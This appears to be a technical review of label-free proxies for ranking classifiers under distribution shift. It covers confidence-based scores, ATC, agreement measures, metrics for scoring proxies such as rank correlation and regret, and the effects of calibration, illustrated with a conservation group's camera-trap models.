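# Label-free proxies for ranking models under distribution shift

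## The problem of ranking models without target labels

People often use machine-learning classifiers on data that differs from the training data. For example, a hospital may use a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's scans. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. It usually lowers accuracy, and by different amounts for different models, so the model with the best score on the original test data may not be the best one for the new data. Users who have labels for the new data can measure each model's accuracy and choose the most accurate. Without labels, they can rank the models by a label-free proxy, which is a number they can compute without knowing the right answers, such as a model's average confidence or how often it agrees with other models.

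For example, a conservation group has trained several animal classifiers (the candidate pool) on labelled photos from its old camera-trap sites (the source). It now has thousands of photos from a new site (the target), but nobody has labelled them yet. The group knows each candidate's source accuracy, which is its accuracy on labelled old-site photos held out from training. It wants the candidate with the highest target accuracy, but it cannot measure target accuracy without labels. It could simply choose the candidate with the highest source accuracy, so a proxy is only worth computing if it does better than that.

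Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *LaF*, describe two networks for iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photos. Their accuracies were 75.74% and 76.60% on the initial test data, but 76.82% and 65.30% on shifted data. Someone choosing by the initial test would have taken the second network for its 0.86-point lead and lost 11.52 points on the shifted data. That loss is the regret of the choice, defined as the target accuracy of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one.

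Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the source data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared training methods on the first version of DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets, and its results showed how much model selection matters. ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains with selection by source accuracy, 63.8% with selection by holding out one training domain at a time, and 68.9% with selection by target labels. These figures are now dated, and most of the drop to 63.8% comes from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, but on the testbed's camera-trap photos selection with target labels raised ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%.

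*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between two easily confused tasks, estimating the accuracy of a single fixed model on many unlabelled datasets and ranking many models on a single unlabelled dataset. The conservation group has the ranking task, because it has several candidate models for one new site and does not much care whether the best one will score 70% or 75% there.

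### What can change between the old sites and the new one

Here x is a photo and y is the animal in it. Under covariate shift, the distribution of photos, p(x), differs between source and target, but the probability of each animal given the photo, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, the camera at the target site hangs lower and fires mostly at night, but any given photo would get the same label at either site. Under label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. For example, the target site has few deer and many foxes, but photos of foxes there look like photos of foxes at the source site.

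Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). At the old sites, a grey, dog-shaped blur at night was nearly always a coyote. Wolves live near the new site, and there the same blur is usually a wolf.

Subpopulation shift is a change in how common certain groups are. Suppose the old photos show hares mostly on snow and rabbits mostly on grass. A classifier can then score well by using only the ground, but this shortcut fails if most hares at the new site sit on grass. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), researchers usually evaluate a model by its accuracy on the worst group when a dataset is built to study this kind of shift, and by its average accuracy when a dataset has whole unseen domains.

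Moving a real camera is likely to bring several of these changes at once. Benchmark builders mostly sort shifts by visible cause. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) list corruption, style, background, time, demographics and camera location among others, with iWildCam under camera location. It is hard to tell from such a cause which probabilities have changed. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) point out that users often do not know whether they face label shift or covariate shift, and that the two can occur together. This matters because the type of shift can decide which model is better, as the next argument shows.

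### What the person choosing has to work with

The survey by Yu and colleagues sorts evaluation methods by whether the test data have labels, lack labels, or do not exist yet. Only the last two cases apply to someone choosing a model without labels, and it helps to split the unlabelled case in two, which gives three situations.

If the group has to choose before the new camera has taken any pictures, it has only the models and the source data. If it has the new photos and still holds its labelled old ones, it can compare the two sets. Or it may have only the models' outputs on the new photos, for instance because it downloaded the models without their training data. In that case it might not even know their source accuracy, since only 21 of the 165 models that Hu and colleagues collected came with a performance report.

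| Proxy family | Least access it needs | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance penalties | Source data only | Behaviour on several labelled training domains |
| Flatness of the loss | Source data only | Model weights and training loss |
| Calibration on source data | Source data only | Confidence and labels on held-out source data |
| Thresholded confidence (ATC) | Source data plus target inputs | A threshold from labelled source data, confidence on the target |
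| Distance between datasets | Source data plus target inputs | Source and target inputs; regression also needs labels from past shifts |
| Consistency under augmentation | Target inputs, which the user can alter and rerun | Predictions on changed copies of each input |
| Mean confidence | Model outputs only | Predicted probabilities |
| Class spread | Model outputs only | Predicted probabilities or classes |
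| Agreement between models | Model outputs only | Predicted classes of several models; some versions add source accuracy |

In the formulas given by Deng and colleagues, mean confidence is the average of the highest class probability over the target inputs, and calculating it requires no source data. ATC uses the same probabilities but also needs labelled source data to set a threshold, chosen so that the share of source inputs above it equals the model's source accuracy.

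### Why no proxy works without an assumption

Even if the group knew the full joint distribution p(x, y) of the source and the exact distribution of photos at the new site, it might still be unable to determine a model's accuracy there. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only if these two distributions, together with some assumption about the shift, leave exactly one possible p(y|x) for the target.

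One direction of the proof is immediate, since a single p(y|x) fixes the error of every classifier. For the other direction, suppose two different rules for labelling the new photos both fit everything the group knows. In a two-class task, fox or no fox, suppose a classifier answers "no fox" wherever the first rule gives fox a higher probability than the second does, and "fox" wherever it gives a lower one. This classifier has a strictly higher error under the first rule than under the second. But the photos and the source data are the same in both cases, so any estimation method returns the same answer, which is wrong under at least one of the rules.

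The two rules can be ordinary. Garg and colleagues give an example in which covariate shift and label shift both explain the same target inputs but imply different errors. Here is a simpler version with invented numbers. At the old sites, half the animals are foxes and half are coyotes, and 90% of the foxes and 30% of the coyotes look reddish. Candidate A predicts "fox" for every reddish animal and "coyote" for every grey one, and has 80% source accuracy. Candidate B always predicts "coyote" and has 50%. At the new site, 36% of the animals look reddish.

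If this is label shift, foxes now make up 10% of the animals, the share that produces 36% reddish animals. A then scores 72% and B scores 90%. If it is covariate shift, three in four reddish animals are still foxes and seven in eight grey ones are still coyotes, as at the old sites. A then scores 83% and B scores 65%. The better model therefore depends on the type of shift, even though the unlabelled photos are identical in both cases.

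Collecting more photos does not help, because a larger unlabelled sample gives a more precise estimate of the input distribution but cannot be used to identify the labelling mechanism. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point for the related problem of attaching a guaranteed set of possible labels to each input. Randomising the method does not help either, because a randomised rule has the same output distribution whichever labelling mechanism is present.

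### The photos on which two models disagree

Ranking models without target labels has the same problem as estimating their accuracy, even though a ranking requires less information. The reason is simpler and more useful than the general proof.

Take two candidates A and B in a two-class task. On photos where they give the same answer they are both right or both wrong, so those photos cancel from the comparison. Let d be the share of photos on which they differ, and let p be the share of those that A gets right. With two classes B must be right on the rest, so

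accuracy(A) − accuracy(B) = dp − d(1 − p) = d(2p − 1).

With 1,000 photos and d = 20%, the candidates differ on 200. If p = 0.7, A is right on 140 of them and B on 60, so A is 8 points ahead overall. If p = 0.3, A is 8 points behind. The winner depends on whether p is above or below one half. Anyone can measure d from the predictions alone, but the unlabelled data allow any value of p from 0, where B wins by d, to 1, where A wins by d. In the fox and coyote example, A and B differ on the 36% of animals that look reddish. There, p is 0.25 under label shift, which puts A 18 points behind, and 0.75 under covariate shift, which puts A 18 points ahead.

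With more than two classes, both models can be wrong on a disputed photo. The difference in their accuracy is then d, the share of photos on which they disagree, times (the share of disputed photos A gets right minus the share B gets right), which still cannot exceed d in either direction. The group can therefore be certain, without labels, of the most accuracy it could lose by picking the wrong one of two candidates. If they disagree on 2% of the photos, the choice hardly matters because it changes accuracy by at most two percentage points.

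*Sharp Target-Domain Certificates for Quantum-Kernel Advantage under Distribution Shift* (2026) turns the same reasoning into exact bounds. It compares one fixed classifier with the best of several others and computes the smallest and largest difference in loss over every possible labelling of the target batch. When two models are compared on accuracy in a two-class problem with no labels, the difference can range from −d to d, where d is the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. Labels for the inputs on which they agree would not change this range. For the same reason, Hu and colleagues drop every input on which all models agree before ranking them.

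A few well-chosen labels can therefore be enough to choose between models. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, revealed labels only for inputs on which at least two candidates disagreed, and these were enough to choose by accuracy in all 108 conditions of the experiment. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, examined 3,200 pairs of classifiers on tabular and network-security tasks and found that a pair disagreed on about 55 of 500 items on average. Labelling only those items would be enough to determine which classifier is more accurate on that batch.

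The cancellation holds for accuracy but not for every metric. F1, which combines how many of the positives a model finds with how many of its positive answers are right, is a counterexample. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues describe ten items, of which exactly four are positive. Two classifiers disagree on three items, only one of which is positive. One classifier calls all three positive and the other calls all three negative. Both call three of the other items positive and the remaining four negative. The classifier that answered "negative" on the disputed items is ahead in accuracy by one item in ten, wherever the other three positives lie. If they are among the items both called negative, its F1 is lower than the other classifier's, at 0 against 1/5. If they are the three items both called positive, its F1 is higher, at 6/7 against 4/5.

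### What each family assumes about p

Some assumptions about the shift are strong enough to determine p. Under covariate shift, the group can take the old photos on which A and B disagreed, give more weight to those that resemble the new ones, and count how often each model was right. This requires the new photos to fall within the range of the old ones. Under label shift, the group would reweight by species instead. Chen and colleagues prove that a looser condition can also be enough. The labels and a few features may shift together, as long as the remaining features are informative enough and keep the same distribution given the labels and the shifted features. However, the group cannot confirm from the unlabelled photos that the chosen condition holds.

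Most proxies rest on vaguer assumptions. Ranking by mean confidence assumes that when two models differ, the more confident one is usually right. It also averages over all the photos, including those on which the candidates agree, which by the identity above have no bearing on which is more accurate. One candidate can therefore rank higher only because it gives higher probabilities to answers that both give. ATC instead assumes that each candidate's confidence threshold carries over from the old sites to the new one.

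Class spread measures how evenly a model's predictions are distributed over the classes. Deng and colleagues motivate it by observing that a model under shift often overpredicts a few classes and neglects the others. Using it to choose between A and B assumes that, where they disagree, the model with the more even predictions is right more often. This is reasonable if the animals at the new site are fairly mixed, but if nine photos in ten show deer, the better classifier should have the less even predictions.

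Agreement proxies rely on the majority usually being right on disputed photos. They fail when most of the pool makes the same mistake, which can easily happen when the candidates were trained on the same sites. Consistency proxies score a model higher if its answers stay the same after a crop or a change of colour, which assumes that unstable answers are more often wrong. Dataset distance assumes that accuracy falls as the target moves away from the source, and regression on past shifts also assumes that the new shift resembles the earlier ones. The distance between two sets of photos is the same for every candidate, so it can rank models only if it is measured in each model's own internal features.

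Source-only proxies require the strongest assumptions. Ranking by an invariance penalty assumes that a model that behaved consistently across the old sites will also do so at the new one, a kind of assumption that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call untestable. Ranking by flatness assumes that models less sensitive to changes in their weights are more accurate on new photos, and ranking by source calibration assumes the same of models whose confidence matches their accuracy on old photos. Because these proxies use no target data, each gives the group the same ranking for a snowy pass as for a desert. When the true order differs between two sites, as it did between the two test sets for the iWildCam pair, that ranking must be wrong for at least one of them.

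## Scoring a proxy by rank correlation, absolute error and regret

Researchers test a proxy on labeled target data. They compute the proxy for each candidate model without the labels, use the labels to measure each model's target accuracy, and compare the two sets of scores. Different ways of comparing them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same proxy.

Suppose the conservation group labels its new photos and finds that its four candidates have target accuracies of 80%, 78%, 76% and 74%. Before labelling, it had estimated these accuracies with two different proxies.

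| | A | B | C | D | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80 | 78 | 76 | 74 | | | |
| Close estimates | 76.5 | 77 | 77.5 | 78 | 2.5 | −1 | 6 |
| Low estimates | 60 | 58 | 56 | 54 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between an estimate and the true accuracy. The close estimates are off by 2.5 points on average, but they rank the candidates in reverse order. Using them, the group would have chosen D and lost 6 points, while a random pick would have lost 3 on average. The low estimates are off by 20 points but lead to the right choice.

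### Why a shared bias does no harm

Write the proxy's score for model i as its target accuracy plus a bias, s_i = a_i + b_i. The difference between two models' scores is then

s_i − s_j = (a_i − a_j) + (b_i − b_j).

If every model has the same bias, the last term is zero and the scores differ by as much as the accuracies do. This is true of the low estimates, where every bias is −20. The proxy ranks a better model i below a worse model j exactly when b_j − b_i is larger than a_i − a_j. The close estimates have biases of −3.5, −1, 1.5 and 4. From each candidate to the next less accurate one, the bias rises by 2.5 points but the accuracy falls by only 2, so the proxy reverses every pair.

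The same equation limits regret. If the proxy picks model c when model m is best, then s_c is at least s_m, so a_m − a_c is at most b_c − b_m. Regret therefore cannot exceed the gap between the largest and smallest bias in the pool, which is 7.5 points for the close estimates. Estimates do guarantee a good choice if they are accurate enough for every model. For example, if no estimate is more than 1 point off, regret is at most 2 points.

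The bias of mean confidence is the overconfidence gap, which is a model's mean confidence on the target data minus its accuracy there. If every candidate is overconfident by 15 points, mean confidence has an absolute error of 15 points but still ranks the models perfectly. Some proxies, such as sharpness, are not on the accuracy scale, so they have no absolute error. They rank the models correctly if the score always rises, or always falls, with accuracy.

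A shared bias does matter if the group has to decide whether to use any of the models. If it needs at least 70% accuracy, the low estimates would lead it to reject four acceptable models. Mean absolute error is the right measure for that decision.

### Measures of order

Spearman's correlation compares each model's rank by score with its rank by accuracy. With n models, no ties, and d_i for the difference between model i's two ranks, it is

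ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's correlation equals the ordinary linear correlation computed on ranks, as Vigna (2014) notes in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*. Without ties, Kendall's correlation, τ, is the number of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Each swap of neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other lowers τ by the same amount.

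Both correlations treat a mistake at the top of the list like a mistake at the bottom. Whether a proxy swaps only A and B or only C and D, ρ is 0.8 and τ is 0.67, but only the first swap leads the group to choose B, which is 2 points less accurate than A. Vigna's weighted version of Kendall's correlation gives each model a weight of 1/(r + 1), where r is its rank counted from zero at the top, and gives each pair the sum of its two models' weights. It compares the total weight of the correctly ordered pairs with that of the incorrectly ordered pairs, once using ranks from the scores and once using ranks from the accuracies, and averages the results. Swapping A and B now gives 0.52, and swapping C and D gives 0.81.

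Vigna designed weighted Kendall's τ, which gives more weight to the top ranks, for ranking web pages. On English Wikipedia, PageRank and the number of incoming links, two measures of a page's importance, pick nearly the same top pages. Yet unweighted τ between them is only 0.75, because the order of millions of obscure pages is mostly noise. Weighted τ is 0.95. Deng and colleagues report it alongside Spearman's correlation when they rank models. However, its weights depend only on rank, so swapping the top two models lowers it equally whether they are 0.1 or 10 points apart.

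R-squared, the coefficient of determination, is the share of the variation in accuracy explained by a straight line fitted to the scores. It is the same whether the line rises or falls, so it is 1 for both sets of estimates in the example. Yu and colleagues report a real case in ODP-Bench. On the artworks in the PACS dataset, an energy-based score called MDE had an R-squared of 0.881 and a rank correlation of −0.911. A reversed ranking like this is useful only to someone who knows beforehand that it is reversed.

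Outliers can also make R-squared overstate how well a score ranks models. On the real-world photos of OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects, the confidence score MaNo had an R-squared of 0.912 but a rank correlation of only 0.475. Several models there were less than 40% accurate, and a line from a few very weak models to a cluster of good ones fits well whatever the order within the cluster. R-squared can also understate how well a score ranks models. Another score had an R-squared of 0.475 but a rank correlation of 0.793, because it rose with accuracy along a curve.

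| Measure | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | Whether a particular model is accurate enough to use |
| R-squared | Whether a straight line can convert the score into an accuracy estimate |
| Spearman's or Kendall's correlation | How to order the whole pool |
| Weighted Kendall's correlation | How to order the pool when mistakes near the top matter most |
| Regret of the best model on a shortlist | Which few models to test further |
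| Regret of the top-ranked model | Which single model to use |

The shortlist matters when the group can label a few photos and compare, say, three finalists. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026) uses rank correlations to evaluate the full ordering and regret to evaluate the decision to train only the top few candidates further.

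All of these measures should compare the proxy with target accuracy. Some studies instead use the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus target accuracy. A model that falls from 75% to 70% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 95% to 80%, but it is the worse choice. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) scores selection by this gap and warns that doing so can favour a run with lower accuracy on both source and target.

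### How often correlation and regret disagree

Regret often rises when correlation falls. *NEX* (2026) ranks variants of language models without answer keys. One change to its scoring rule lowered its linear correlation with accuracy from 0.778 to 0.673 and raised regret from 2.67 to 3.83 points. But when the method had more problems to learn from, correlation soon levelled off while regret kept falling.

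*Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method with the better ranking score also picks the better model. It studied six methods for choosing among 43 vision-language models using only text descriptions of the target and the models' accuracy on other tasks, and compared them in pairs on each of 22 tasks. In 43.1% of comparisons, the method with the higher Kendall's correlation within the top five picked the worse model, which is not far from chance. In those cases, its pick was on average 2.46 points less accurate than the other method's. This version of the correlation covers only the models that appear in both the predicted and the true top five, so it is noisier than a correlation over the whole pool. The share of the true top five that a method found was a better guide, but the method with the higher share still picked the worse model in 25.7%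 of comparisons.

A proxy's rank correlation can be higher or lower among the models it ranks highest than over the whole pool. ImageNet-A contains images that a strong model misclassified, and most models do badly on it. Yu and colleagues report that MaNo's rank correlation there was 0.417 over the whole pool but 0.927 among the tenth of models that MaNo ranked highest. On part of NICO++, a dataset of objects against different backgrounds, ATC's correlation was 0.952 overall but only 0.455 within its top ten.

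Regret on any one target depends on a single pick, which may be lucky, so it needs averaging over many targets. Two points of regret also mean more when the candidates' accuracies span 6 points than when they span 40, so some researchers divide regret by the range of accuracies in the pool. But a single broken model at 10% accuracy would stretch the range in the example from 6 points to 70 and make almost any choice look good. Kwon and colleagues therefore measure the range down to the weakest model that a standard box-plot rule does not count as an outlier.

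### How the pool changes the correlation

Adding weak models to a pool can raise the rank correlation without improving the choice of model. Suppose the conservation group's pool contains a broken model with 30% accuracy, and the proxy with the close estimates also gives it 30%. The rank correlation rises from −1 to 0, the mean absolute error falls to 2, and R-squared is 0.98. If there are four broken models, at 30%, 28%, 26% and 24%, and the proxy ranks them in the right order below the others, the rank correlation is 0.76. In both cases the group still chooses D and loses 6 points.

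A narrow range of accuracies has the opposite effect. If the biases are unrelated to the accuracies, the linear correlation between score and accuracy is

σ_a / √(σ_a² + σ_b²),

where σ_a is the standard deviation of the accuracies and σ_b that of the biases. With σ_b at 2 points, the correlation is 0.98 in a pool whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, and 0.45 in a pool where it is 1 point. The proxy's errors are the same size in both. The low correlation may do little harm, though, since regret cannot exceed the distance between the best and worst candidates. A correlation therefore means little without the range of accuracies behind it.

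When the models in a pool have similar accuracies, their "true" order is itself uncertain. The CelebA test set in ODP-Bench contains only 180 images. If two models disagree on 10% of them, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so even a perfect proxy could appear to misorder models whose accuracies differ by less than that.

Small pools make the correlation coarse. With six models, swapping one pair of neighbours gives Σd² = 2, so

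ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943.

With six models, swapping one pair of neighbours in the ranking lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.943, and no value in between is possible. The next possible values are 0.886, for two separate swaps, and 0.829, for three separate swaps or one model two places too high or too low. A difference of 0.1 between two proxies can therefore result from how they order one or two close pairs of models.

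Regret also depends on the pool. *AgentSSL* (2026) tested label-free scores for choosing among machine-learning programs. For three scores that measure agreement between groupings of the data, it reports regrets of 0% and 3% on one group of tasks from the image dataset CLEVR, and 15% and 39% on another.

### One model on many test sets, or many models on one

Many of the high correlations in this field come from following a single model across many test sets, whereas the conservation group has to rank several models on one. To compare the two tests, split the bias into a part that belongs to the model, a part that belongs to the test set, and a remainder:

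score = accuracy + model bias + test-set bias + remainder.

When researchers compare models on one test set, the test-set bias is the same for every model and does not affect the ranking, but the models' own biases can distort it. Testing a proxy on a single model across test sets cannot detect this problem, because that model's bias is constant and does not affect the correlation.

Suppose candidate A is 80%, 60% and 40% accurate at three sites, with mean confidence of 85%, 65% and 45%. Candidate B is 75%, 55% and 35% accurate, with mean confidence of 90%, 70% and 50%. For each candidate, confidence is perfectly correlated with accuracy across the sites. But B is more confident and less accurate than A at every site, so ranking by confidence picks the worse model at all three.

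In tests by Deng and colleagues, scores that worked well for fixed models across test sets ranked different models poorly on one noisy test set. For three networks trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, each tested on many altered and newly collected sets, ATC had an average R-squared of 0.902 and mean confidence 0.891. When the same scores were used to rank 65 networks on one version of CIFAR-10 with heavy added noise, the rank correlations were 0.220 and 0.049, respectively. R-squared and rank correlation are different measures, and the ranking failure was not general, since ATC reached 0.992 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set.

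Testing a proxy only on similar models hides some of the same error. Yu and colleagues note that some earlier papers computed correlations only among models of the same architecture and mostly got values above 0.95. Models with the same architecture probably have similar biases, which would cancel when the models are ranked. Real candidate pools often mix architectures, and ODP-Bench computes its correlations across them.

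### Why source accuracy has to be in the table

A proxy can have a high rank correlation and still be worse than ranking by source accuracy, which needs no target data. In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (August 2026) ranked six pretrained models by how well they would detect pneumonia in PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays from a hospital whose data none of the models had been trained on. They repeated this with three labelled source datasets. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it.

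The proxy sorts the target images by the model's predicted probability of pneumonia and cuts them into equal bins. For each bin, it labels every image "healthy", adds source images of real pneumonia, and trains a small classifier on the mixture. It then labels the same images "pneumonia", adds healthy source images, and trains another. It tests both classifiers on held-out labeled source images. If nearly all the images in the bin are healthy, the classifier trained with the "healthy" label should do much better. If the bin is mixed, neither label is right and the two should do about equally well. Large differences across the bins give a high score and suggest that the model separates the two classes well. The score ignores the sign of each difference, so a model that consistently confused sick with healthy could score as well as a good one.

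The table gives Spearman's correlation with the true order on PadChest when each model had a small classifier trained on source labels.

| Source dataset | Label-free score | Source AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| CheXpert | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 0.943 | 0.829 |

A random order of six models would do as well as the proxy only once in 120 tries, so the proxy almost certainly carries some information about performance. But against source AUC it has one win, one tie and one loss, and each 0.943 is one swap of adjacent models away from a perfect ranking. The three rows are also not independent trials, since they use the same six pretrained models and the same target collection. When the models classified images from text prompts, with no training on source labels, source AUC ranked them better than the proxy did for two of the three sources.

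Larrea and colleagues report correlations but not regret. They say the models their score ranked in the wrong order were intermediate ones with similar AUC, so its top-ranked model was probably the best one each time. One cannot tell from the correlation of 0.829 for source AUC whether that ranking also put the best model first.

The case for their proxy is stronger when the labelled source is small. With 100 held-out NIH images, the average correlation was 0.911 for the label-free score and 0.749 for source AUC. With 50 images, the label-free score did better for all three sources. However, they shrank only the held-out set and kept the full training set, which also provides the proxy's labelled images. A hospital with thousands of labelled scans could hold out more of them, and one with 50 in total could not reproduce this test.

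Simple baselines can also beat methods designed for model selection. In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, choosing the model with the highest average accuracy on the other tasks gave a regret of 5.83 points, against 7.11 and 7.39 for two earlier selection methods. Their own method did better, at 4.66, by giving more weight to tasks that resembled the target.

Models that are good on the source are often good on the target too, so a proxy can correlate highly with target accuracy just by tracking source accuracy, without adding any new information. To show whether a proxy is worth computing, a study needs to score source accuracy as a baseline on the same pool of models and the same target. Preferably, it should also report the regret of the model chosen by the proxy and of the model chosen by source accuracy.

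## Prediction confidence and thresholded confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen class. It is also called the maximum softmax probability, after the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. If every candidate's confidence matched its chance of being right on the target, mean confidence would equal target accuracy and rank the pool correctly, apart from sampling noise. Neural networks are rarely that well calibrated, and most of the other scores in this section try to correct for the miscalibration.

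### The four scores

Write p_k(x) for the probability of class k on input x. Mean confidence is the average over the target inputs of

max_k p_k(x).

Negative entropy replaces the maximum with

Σ_k p_k(x) log p_k(x),

which is 0 when all the probability is on one class and −log K when it is spread evenly over K classes. It uses every probability, not just the largest. With three species, the outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) have the same confidence, but their negative entropies are −0.69 and −1.03, because the first rules out one animal. The two averages can also disagree with only two classes. A model with confidences of 0.75 and 0.75 on two photos has the same mean confidence as one with 0.99 and 0.51, but the second has the higher mean negative entropy, at −0.37 against −0.56.

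Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, introduced the difference of confidences. It uses the drop in mean confidence from source to target as an estimate of the drop in accuracy:

estimated target accuracy = source accuracy − (source confidence − target confidence).

A second version fits a regression line from confidence drops to accuracy drops, using shifted datasets that have labels.

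Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, gives each input a score, which can be the model's confidence or negative entropy. It chooses a threshold t so that the share of source inputs scoring at least t matches the model's source accuracy, then estimates target accuracy as the share of target inputs scoring at least t.

| Score | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | Target probabilities | A number from 1/K to 1, readable as an accuracy |
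| Mean negative entropy | Target probabilities | A number from −log K to 0, not on the accuracy scale |
| Difference of confidences | Target and source probabilities, source accuracy | An accuracy estimate, which can fall below 0 or above 1 |
| ATC | Target and source probabilities, source accuracy | An accuracy estimate from 0 to 1 |

### ATC on ten old photos and ten new ones

Suppose one of the conservation group's candidate models only classifies photos as fox or not fox. The table lists its confidence on ten labelled photos from the old sites and ten unlabelled photos from the new site, with each set sorted from high to low.

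| Photo | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old sites | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Answer | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| New site | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The candidate is right on seven of the ten old photos, so seven of them must score above the threshold. Any threshold between 0.70 and 0.80 works, such as 0.75. Five of the ten new photos score above 0.75, so ATC estimates a target accuracy of 50%.

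Mean confidence is 75% on the new photos and 82.3% on the old ones, so the difference of confidences gives an estimate of 70 − (82.3 − 75) = 62.7%. The three estimates from the same outputs therefore span 25 points.

The threshold does not have to separate right answers from wrong ones. Old photo 5 is wrong but above it and old photo 8 is right but below it, and these two mistakes cancel. On the target, ATC's bias is

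(share of inputs that are wrong but above t) − (share that are right but below t).

The bias is zero on the source by construction. It stays zero on the target only if confident errors and low-confidence correct predictions still cancel out.

Garg and colleagues prove that confident errors and low-confidence correct answers balance in one simple setting. A linear two-class model uses a reliable feature and a shortcut, and the only change between source and target is how often the shortcut is right. Errors and low-confidence answers both come from inputs on which the shortcut is misleading, so both become more common at the same rate and the threshold set on source data still works on the target. The balance can break if the reliable feature's range also shrinks. Some of the low-confidence correct answers then disappear while the errors remain, and ATC overestimates accuracy.

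### When mean confidence picks the better model

For mean confidence, the bias in the earlier ranking condition is the overconfidence gap. If model A is more accurate than model B, mean confidence ranks A first only if A's lead in accuracy is larger than the amount by which B's gap exceeds A's. Suppose A is 80% accurate and 5 points overconfident, so its mean confidence is 85%, and B is 76% accurate. If B is 8 points overconfident, its mean confidence is 84% and A ranks first. If B is 10 points overconfident, its mean confidence is 86% and B ranks first.

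The bias of the difference of confidences is the target gap minus the source gap, or how much overconfidence grew under the shift. A candidate that is 15 points overconfident everywhere therefore gets an exact estimate. The method would choose the better candidate at all three sites in the earlier example, where mean confidence chose the worse one. It fails when the worse model's overconfidence grows more than the better model's, by a margin larger than the difference in their accuracy.

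### Changing confidence without improving the answers

Dividing a network's raw outputs by a temperature T before the softmax changes its confidence without changing its answers. The probabilities become sharper if T is below 1 and flatter if it is above 1, but the largest output stays the largest. Practitioners usually choose T on labelled source data, which is called temperature scaling.

In a two-class task, setting T = ½ changes a confidence of p to p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). For the fox classifier, this raises mean confidence on the new photos from 75% to 82.8% without changing any of its answers. The ATC threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.90, but the same five photos are above it, so the ATC estimate is still 50%.

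In a two-class task, ATC gives the same estimate at any temperature. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) proves that ATC depends only on how its score ranks the inputs. With two classes, changing the temperature preserves that ranking. Confidence and negative entropy also rank the inputs identically, so ATC gives the same estimate with either. The results of Garg and colleagues are consistent with this. On CivilComments, a two-class task of detecting toxic comments, they list a single average error for ATC, 7.14 points, while temperature scaling reduced the error of mean confidence from 16.76 to 11.03.

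With three or more classes, temperature can change which of two outputs has the higher confidence. The output (0.52, 0.48, 0) has a higher confidence than (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), but at T = ½ their confidences become 0.54 and 0.67. ATC can then change too, though usually by less than mean confidence does. On natural shifts of ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced the error of confidence-based ATC from 3.88 to 2.17 points and that of mean confidence from 18.13 to 6.02.

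In the fox example, setting T = ½ barely changes the difference-of-confidences estimate, from 62.7% to 62.6%, because it happens to raise source and target confidence by nearly the same amount. Every confidence approaches 1/K at very high temperatures and 1 at very low ones, so in both cases the difference between source and target disappears and the estimate approaches source accuracy. Temperature scaling makes source confidence roughly equal to source accuracy, which brings the estimate close to mean confidence. On the same ImageNet shifts, scaling reduced the error of the difference of confidences from 8.13 to 5.76 points and that of mean confidence from 18.13 to 6.02.

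During training, label smoothing takes a small share ε of each label from the true class and spreads it evenly over all K classes. If the true probability of a class given the photo is q, a network that fits the smoothed labels perfectly outputs (1 − ε)q + ε/K instead of q. The most probable class stays the same but confidence falls. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, 0.90 becomes 0.82. If the group trained one candidate with label smoothing and an otherwise equal one without it, the second would have a mean confidence about 8 points higher and would rank above the first without being more accurate.

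Mixup trains a network on blends of two photos and blends their labels to match, for example 70% fox and 30% coyote. The network learns to give intermediate probabilities between its training examples, which usually makes it less confident, but no fixed formula relates its outputs to those of a network trained without mixup. Because real networks do not fit their labels perfectly, label smoothing and mixup both change some predictions and may raise or lower accuracy. Confidence and accuracy may change by different amounts, or even in opposite directions. Raw mean confidence is therefore a poor way to rank models trained with different methods.

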